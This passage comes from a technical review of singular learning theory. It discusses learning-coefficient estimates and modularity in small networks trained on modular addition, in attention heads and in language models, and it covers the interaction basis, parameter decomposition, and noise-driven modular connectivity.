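The estimates of λ are off by a factor of at least two, but this matters little for comparing four circuits with seven if the error is similar across networks of one architecture. A spread of 10% is hard to reconcile with a λ proportional to the number of circuits. The reason for the small spread is much less certain, because the number of circuits varied by chance between runs, and Panickssery and Vaintrob did not remove circuits from a trained network and estimate λ again. They found, however, that keeping only one of the learned frequencies in the embedding raised the loss far less than keeping only an unlearned one, which supports the idea that a single circuit can do much of the computation.

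The width of the embedding also limits how many circuits a network can hold. Each circuit needs two dimensions, so the width of 12 in the example code allows at most six circuits, and the networks with seven must have been wider. In a run that Vaintrob describes in the dialogue, the network learned five circuits although its embedding had room for 12 circuits. Whatever stops a network from learning more circuits could also affect its λ.

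Panickssery and Vaintrob name further limits. The theory concerns ever larger samples, but the task has only p² possible examples, and its answers contain no noise. It also has many possible answers relative to its number of examples. The task is highly symmetric, because multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant modulo p turns one frequency into another. Circuits of different frequencies therefore perform it equally well, which is unlikely for the parts of a network trained on language or images.

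Panickssery and Vaintrob also estimated λ at 25 points during training, before the network had settled at a minimum. They confined the sampler to directions at right angles to the gradient to stop it from moving towards lower loss. They concluded that the estimates showed the change from memorising to generalising. One reader of their post could not see this change in the curve and suggested that the falling training loss might explain the curve's shape. Another asked how much of the measured freedom came from neurons that were almost never active. The experiment did not distinguish freedom due to inactive neurons from freedom due to redundancy between circuits.

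### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later work on the same task has mostly followed λ through training and has not compared networks by their number of circuits. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks of the hackathon design at p = 53 on 40% of the addition table. Of these, 168 grokked, meaning that they first memorised the training examples and later generalised. Lakkapragada estimated λ before and after this transition and found that the accompanying change in free energy was only weakly related to how long the transition took.

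*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) also used p = 53 and a network with a separate path for each input. Their estimate of λ rose early in training and then declined smoothly. They compared it with an effective number of features, calculated from how evenly a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits activations into many rarely active parts) spreads its activity. That number fell sharply when the network began to generalise. The two measures had a correlation of 0.91, but both changed as training progressed, so this does not show that removing a feature would lower λ.

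*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) contains the most extensive measurements. Its networks have one hidden layer, square each hidden unit's input and were trained on squared error. Averaged over 100 seeds at p = 53, the estimate rose to a peak, then fell while training accuracy stayed the same and accuracy on unseen sums improved. This is better evidence of a link with generalisation than the 2023 curves, although training loss can still change after training accuracy levels off.

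In fully trained networks the estimate again grew linearly with p, but it also grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, even though networks of every width generalised. Panickssery and Vaintrob had found only slightly higher estimates in networks more than three times as large. The difference in loss function may explain part of this discrepancy, since squared error leaves less room for redundant frequencies. The two studies also used different activation functions and training settings.

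*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives the linear growth from a count of independent directions. With K hidden units, each unit has 3p weights and one free rescaling, so

λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

The derivation assumes that all the units do distinct work. If only some do, their number replaces K, so the formula can account for redundancy but does not predict how much occurs. The derivation also assumes that the inputs are varied enough for every change in the weights to affect the outputs, and the addition table is too small for that in a wide network. For K = 1,024 and p = 53, the width used for the training curves, the formula gives 161,792 effective parameters. The complete table has only 53³, or 148,877, output values, and the 40% used for training has about 59,500. The outputs cannot change in more independent ways than there are output values, so half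 the rank must be far below the formula's λ at this width. The experiments support the linear trend but not the formula's absolute values, which the paper treats as uncertain.

The formulas do not explain the fall in λ either. The paper's upper bound on λ for a memorising network is pK/2, about a third of the value for a generalising one. It is lower because it is calculated with the weights into the hidden units held fixed, which leaves out two thirds of the parameters. The evidence that generalising networks have lower λ on this task therefore comes from the sampling estimates.

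## Trained transformers

Researchers know which circuits to look for in networks trained on modular addition, but no one has a list of the parts of a language model. Testing the argument in language models therefore requires finding candidate parts, measuring how strongly they are coupled, and comparing their free parameter directions with those of the whole network. Several groups have proposed parts and found signs of coupling between them, but no one has yet compared the free directions.

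### The interaction basis

The neurons of a layer are one set of coordinates for its activations, but others may make it easier to see which variables interact. Bushnaq and colleagues show theoretically that a ReLU network has coordinates in which each free direction due to low-rank activations or synchronised neurons corresponds to at least one pair of variables in adjacent layers that do not interact. Their construction requires exact redundancy, which trained networks lack, so they propose a different set of coordinates for practical use, the interaction basis.

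The derivation starts from the Hessian of the behavioural loss. For two weights W_ij and W_i′j′ in the same layer, the entry is proportional to

average of (a_j a_j′) · (g_i · g_i′),

where a_j is an activation and g_i is the gradient of the outputs with respect to preactivation p_i. Bushnaq and colleagues then make two assumptions:

- Activations and gradients are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages.
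- Different layers are independent, so the entries that link weights in different layers are zero.

Under these two assumptions, the Hessian of each layer factorises into a matrix G of average activation products and a matrix K of average gradient products. Martens and Grosse had tested them in small networks, and Merullo and colleagues used the same factorisation to edit a language model.

Either assumption can make a direction of zero curvature look curved, but neither can make a curved direction look flat. For example, a layer might have two activations that feed two ReLU units, with preactivations p₁ = a₁ − a₂ and p₂ = a₂ − a₁. If the activations are (1, 0) on half the inputs and (0, 1) on the other half, each unit is on for half of the inputs. The two crossing weights, both −1, contribute to a preactivation only when the unit they feed is off. They are therefore free as long as they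 stay negative, and the effective parameter count is 2. The factorised Hessian gives all four weights the same positive curvature, because each activation is used on some inputs and each unit affects the output on some inputs. It therefore misses the free coupling weights between two modules that are active on different inputs.

The layers of the copying network, whose loss is (θ₁θ₂ − 1)², are not independent. Its Hessian has rank 1, but setting the entries between layers to zero raises the rank to 2. Removing these entries also raises the rank when the free direction comes from rescaling a ReLU unit or mixing synchronised neurons, because both change the weights on either side of a layer together.

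One drops unused directions and rotates the rest to line up with derivatives of the final output, much as in the search for modules described earlier. Rescaling the activations to equal variance before the rotation makes the result independent of the layer's original linear coordinates, except for signs and ties.

In the new coordinates, each input to a linear layer affects at most one output. For example, if y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ + 2x₂, with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, each input affects both outputs, which gives four interactions. In the new coordinates, x₁ + x₂ affects only y₁ + y₂, and x₁ − x₂ affects only y₁ − y₂, so two interactions remain. The layer still has four effective parameters, as does every other two-by-two linear layer with independent inputs, so a sparse interaction graph does not by itself indicate a low λ.

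### Tests of the basis

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq and colleagues tested the version based on the next layer's derivatives, which takes less compute. Their baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which accounts for variance but not for what later layers use. They measured sparsity by how few interactions the network needed to keep its performance.

The interaction basis had a modest advantage over PCA on the five modular addition transformers. In the layer after attention, 3 of its coordinates seemed, by eye, to have no effect on later layers, compared with 14 for PCA. It needed fewer interactions than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the next layer in only three. Its coordinates were not consistently better at isolating single frequencies. Among the ten most important coordinates of each layer, 74 were at least 90% explained by one frequency,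 compared with 68 for PCA, and one network accounted for the whole difference.

The clearest success came from small image classifiers with two hidden layers of 60 units. The interaction basis gave sparser interactions than PCA for every layer and every random seed. In the network described in detail, 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points, although 3,600 are possible between the two hidden layers. The basis also isolated one direction per layer that distinguished animals from vehicles. The direction in the last layer alone separated the two groups almost as well as the whole network (0.932 against 0.946, where guessing scores 0.5). Setting this direction to its average value for the correct group raised the network's accuracy on all ten classes from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports the interpretation. But these networks were weak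 classifiers, only somewhat better than a logistic regression on the pixels.

The language models were GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters, and TinyStories-1M, with 8 layers and one million parameters. In GPT-2 small, the first four coordinates encoded a token's position in the text, which explained about 97% of their variance. A random sample of the other coordinates had no clear meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues could delete 80–95% of the interactions in the attention and feedforward layers while raising the loss by no more than 0.1, an increase they call relatively large, but PCA did nearly as well. Even 5% of the interactions between two layers of 768 variables is about 29,000, far too many to trace by hand.

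The basis did better on TinyStories-1M, where it was consistently sparser than PCA. This could be because the model is smaller or because they used more data to compute the basis. Even so, they judged that a similar gain on GPT-2 small would not be enough for their planned fine-grained search for modules.

They suggest the failure occurs because the basis allows at most one feature per dimension of a layer. Language models may instead store more features than dimensions by letting features share directions, which is called superposition. In that case, no rotation can give each feature its own coordinate. The result is therefore weak evidence about modularity in language models, since the models could have separate parts that these coordinates cannot show.

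### The learning coefficients of attention heads

Attention heads are natural candidates for parts because the architecture already defines them. Wang and colleagues estimated the weight-refined coefficient for each head of a small language model, holding the rest of the network fixed. The model had two layers of eight heads each and no feedforward layers, and it learned to predict text from the Pile, a large public dataset.

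Wang and colleagues first classified the heads by behaviour. Two heads attended to the previous token, one attended to the current token, and two were induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text. The remaining eleven mainly helped predict multigrams, which are common token sequences that may have gaps, such as "neither … nor". They then plotted each head's estimate over the course of training. The curves started out similar and later diverged, and an automatic clustering of the curves recovered the behavioural types. In their comparisons, the estimates distinguished the heads better than the trace or rank of the Hessian did.

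By the end of training, the second-layer heads with low λ estimates were those that a simple rule could describe, including the induction heads. This is consistent with interpreting λ as the information needed to specify a component. It does not show that a simple head makes the network more degenerate overall, because the estimate does not cover changes that involve several heads.

The two induction heads had nearly equal complexity estimates on the training data, but one had a significantly higher estimate on computer code. Removing that head did the most harm to predictions involving punctuation and special characters. A head's apparent complexity therefore depends on the inputs, as does any free direction defined by a loss on data.

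The same study contains direct evidence that the heads are coupled. One second-layer head specialised in closing brackets, and during training it came to rely on the first-layer multigram heads for nested brackets. When Wang and colleagues replaced the input it received from those heads with an average, the loss on nested brackets rose. By the end of training, the same replacement had little effect on brackets that were not nested. A single weight between two modules would not capture this dependence on the input.

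Heads can also resemble each other without being connected. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted linear regressions that predict one head's activations from those of other heads in the same or earlier layers. With five reference heads, the regressions explained on average 76% of the variance in the keys, the vectors that determine which tokens a head attends to. This redundancy is too imprecise to provide free directions. If a coordinate has a variance of 1 and the other heads explain 76% of it, the remainder has a root-mean-square size of about 0.49. At ε = 0.0001, a coordinate counts as unused only if its size is below 0.01. The correlation also does not show that one head uses another's output, because both may respond to the same features of the text.

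### Do the heads' coefficients add up?

Comparing the sum of the heads' coefficients with the coefficient for all the heads varied together would test additivity in a real transformer. The joint coefficient is higher than the sum if free directions in different heads interact, as in the cross w₁²w₂², and lower if one head can compensate for a change in another, as in the copying network.

The two effects can cancel. A network that contained both of these examples side by side would have a sum of 1 and a total of 1, although neither pair is additive. It would therefore be safer to test heads in pairs, using

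λ̂(A and B together) − λ̂(A) − λ̂(B).

This difference is 1/2 for the cross and −1/2 for the copying network. The sixteen heads form 120 pairs, so the calculation is feasible for a model of this size.

The test could work even if the estimates are far from the true λ. If the loss splits into one term per head, the sampling distribution, including the tether, splits in the same way, and the estimates then add exactly at any temperature. The test needs the same nβ and tether strength in every run, and a sampler that explores the distribution properly. Sampling error could still hide a small difference, and Wang and colleagues trust the order of their estimates more than the values.

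Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, in that paper or since. Wang and colleagues use the estimates to compare heads with one another and to follow them through training. Whether the freedom of a whole transformer is the sum of the freedom in its parts therefore remains untested.

### Components and the shape of the loss

Work from 2026 studies components using a related quantity, the susceptibility, which measures how a component responds to a small change in the data. The method samples parameter settings around the trained network, as for λ, and averages a quantity that depends on one component. It then works out how fast this average would change if the data shifted slightly towards a particular input.

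*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) computed susceptibilities for 32 components of a language model and compared them with a baseline that ignores the shape of the loss and samples from a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights. Under the baseline, the susceptibilities of different components were more strongly correlated, and the results were substantially worse. The shape of the loss therefore helps distinguish the components. But two components can respond to different inputs and still have free directions that interact.

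In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem connecting susceptibilities to separation. They studied machines that accept or reject strings, using the noisy instruction tables of Murfet and Troiani. They call a machine path-separable if its accepting and rejecting runs pass through different intermediate states. The susceptibilities form a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each instruction. For a path-separable machine, the block that pairs accepted inputs with instructions on the rejecting side has rank at most 2, however many inputs and instructions there are. The same bound holds for the block that pairs rejected inputs with instructions on the accepting side.

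The estimated ranks agreed with the bound on 38,019 simple machines that gave the same answers on a finite set of test strings. The converse also held within this set, as only path-separable machines had a division of their states for which both blocks had such low rank. So separation can be detectable from the loss without inspecting the program. The theorem does not establish which machines have the lower λ, but a set of thousands of machines that perform the same task, some separated and some not, would be well suited to measuring this. There is no corresponding theorem for transformers.

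### Clusters in trained networks

If training tends to produce modular solutions, the weights of ordinary trained networks should show some separation. There was little separation in the image classifier of Golechha and colleagues. With two clusters, about 60% of the squared weights lay inside the clusters, not much more than a random split would give, and the share fell as the number of clusters rose.

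They report similar results for Pythia-70m, a small pretrained language model, and call the clusters "highly enmeshed". If all internal weights have one size and all crossing weights another, a clusterability of 0.6 means the crossing weights are 82% as large as the internal ones. By the logarithmic rule, such connections would reduce the number of free directions nearly as much as internal ones do.

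Filan and others found in 2021 that vision networks were more modular in their weights than comparable random networks, as Bushnaq and colleagues note. This differs slightly from the finding above, but the two are compatible because a network can be more clustered than chance and still be far from separable.

Clusterability also depends on the coordinates. Suppose two variables each feed one unit, so the weight matrix is the identity and clusterability is 1. If the preceding linear layer outputs them rotated by 45 degrees, the weights that undo the rotation all have size 0.71, and clusterability drops to 0.5 even though the overall computation is the same. In a transformer, many matrices take their input from the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, where the model can represent variables along rotated directions. Low clusterability is therefore evidence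 against separation between individual units, but weaker evidence against separation in some other basis.

Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned language models to have four clusters in their feedforward layers. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a single cluster usually could not make a correct prediction alone, whether or not they had trained the model to be modular. When they fine-tuned Gemma on chemistry problems, the modular version performed worse than the ordinary one. This is only weak evidence that real networks may have no modular solutions with low loss, since brief fine-tuning may fail to find solutions that training from the start would reach.

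### Splitting the parameters

More recently, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) split the weights themselves into parts instead of using neurons or heads. It expresses each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents, each of which responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition, which the interaction basis did not.

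For each input, training pushes the decomposition to use as few subcomponents as possible. All the others must be removable, wholly or partly and in any combination, with little effect on the output. To enforce this, the method searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most and trains the decomposition to reduce that change.

The phrase "in any combination" is close to the definition of free directions that do not interact. If either of two circuits can replace the other, as in the modular addition networks, removing one may do no harm while removing both does. Such a pair fails the test, just as changing both weights raises the loss w₁²w₂² when changing either alone does not. In effect, the method looks for parts whose free directions are independent on each input.

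However, a parameter direction that is free on one input may not be free across the whole dataset. If removing a subcomponent has no effect on 99% of inputs but shifts the output by 1 on the rest, the behavioural loss rises by 0.01, a hundred times a cutoff of 0.0001. A network can use few of its parameters on each input and still need nearly all of them across the dataset, so a sparse decomposition does not imply a low λ.

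Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method reproduced the model's outputs with fewer active parts than comparable activation-based methods, and many of the subcomponents had a recognisable role. One query subcomponent in an attention layer responds to some forms of verbs such as "to be". It interacts with two specific key subcomponents, and together with one of them it detects "it" followed by such a verb. This looks like the sparse interaction that the earlier graphs of GPT-2 small did not show, although it was found in a different model and for selected behaviours.

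Most subcomponents in the attention layers span several heads. If these subcomponents are the network's real parts, a test of additivity over heads would split them, and the heads could interact strongly even if the subcomponents did not. A test over clusters of units would have the same problem. A better test would sample along the subcomponents' directions, alone and in pairs, and compare the estimates.

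### Noise as a cause of modularity

Even if a trained network had clear modules, something other than degeneracy could have produced them. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) propose one such cause in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units to compute four outputs, each a different nonlinear function of its own input. A network can do this with four separate channels or by mixing the inputs and later unmixing them.

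The networks were trained with random noise added to each hidden unit, with a variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is the unit's activation. With no noise, or with noise of constant size (α = 0), the networks learned mixed solutions. When α was 1 or 2, more active units were noisier, and the weights separated into four groups. The task was the same each time, so its modular structure was not enough to produce modular networks.

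The reason is visible in the average extra loss that the noise causes in a network with one hidden layer,

σ² Σ W_ij² |h_j|^α,

where W_ij is the weight from hidden unit j to output i and σ is the noise strength. For α = 0 this is ordinary weight decay, under which mixing the hidden units costs nothing extra. For larger α, the penalty falls on activity that has strong outgoing weights. The earlier ReLU example, in which two spare units both compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and cancel at the output, shows the effect. Without noise the cancellation is perfect. With independent noise on the two units, their signals still cancel but their errors do not, so training favours switching them off. Nonlinearity matters here: a linear network with α = 2 stayed fully mixed.

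This penalty is related to flatness, but it does not measure λ, and neither does any other average rise in loss under random weight changes. With α = 2, the noise has the same effect as multiplying all of a unit's outgoing weights by a common random factor, which typically differs from 1 by 10% at the strength Qian and colleagues used. In the example with cancelling units, the modular solution has both a lower penalty and a lower λ, so if training found it, we could not tell which of the two was responsible.

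The networks trained without noise are more informative. If low λ gave modular solutions a strong advantage, one would expect some separation on a task this easy to divide, but Qian and colleagues found none. They describe modular solutions as a vanishingly small part of all solutions, which Bushnaq and colleagues had conceded was possible. That alone does not determine λ, because any exact pattern of weights has zero volume, and λ depends on the volume of nearly equivalent settings around it. But the result agrees with the exact counts for one layer of ReLU units, where working units add the same amount to λ whether they are modular or dense. The units in this experiment were also leaky, passing on a tenth of any negative input, so a spare unit could not free all its parameters by switching off.

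Stronger noise made the networks more modular but also raised their error on new inputs, and the amount of training data needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of independent parts. Qian and colleagues worked with small feedforward networks, so their results do not show that noise accounts for any structure in language models. But their setup produces modular and mixed networks with the same architecture and task, so one could compare λ between them with the noise switched off, a comparison the retina experiments lacked.
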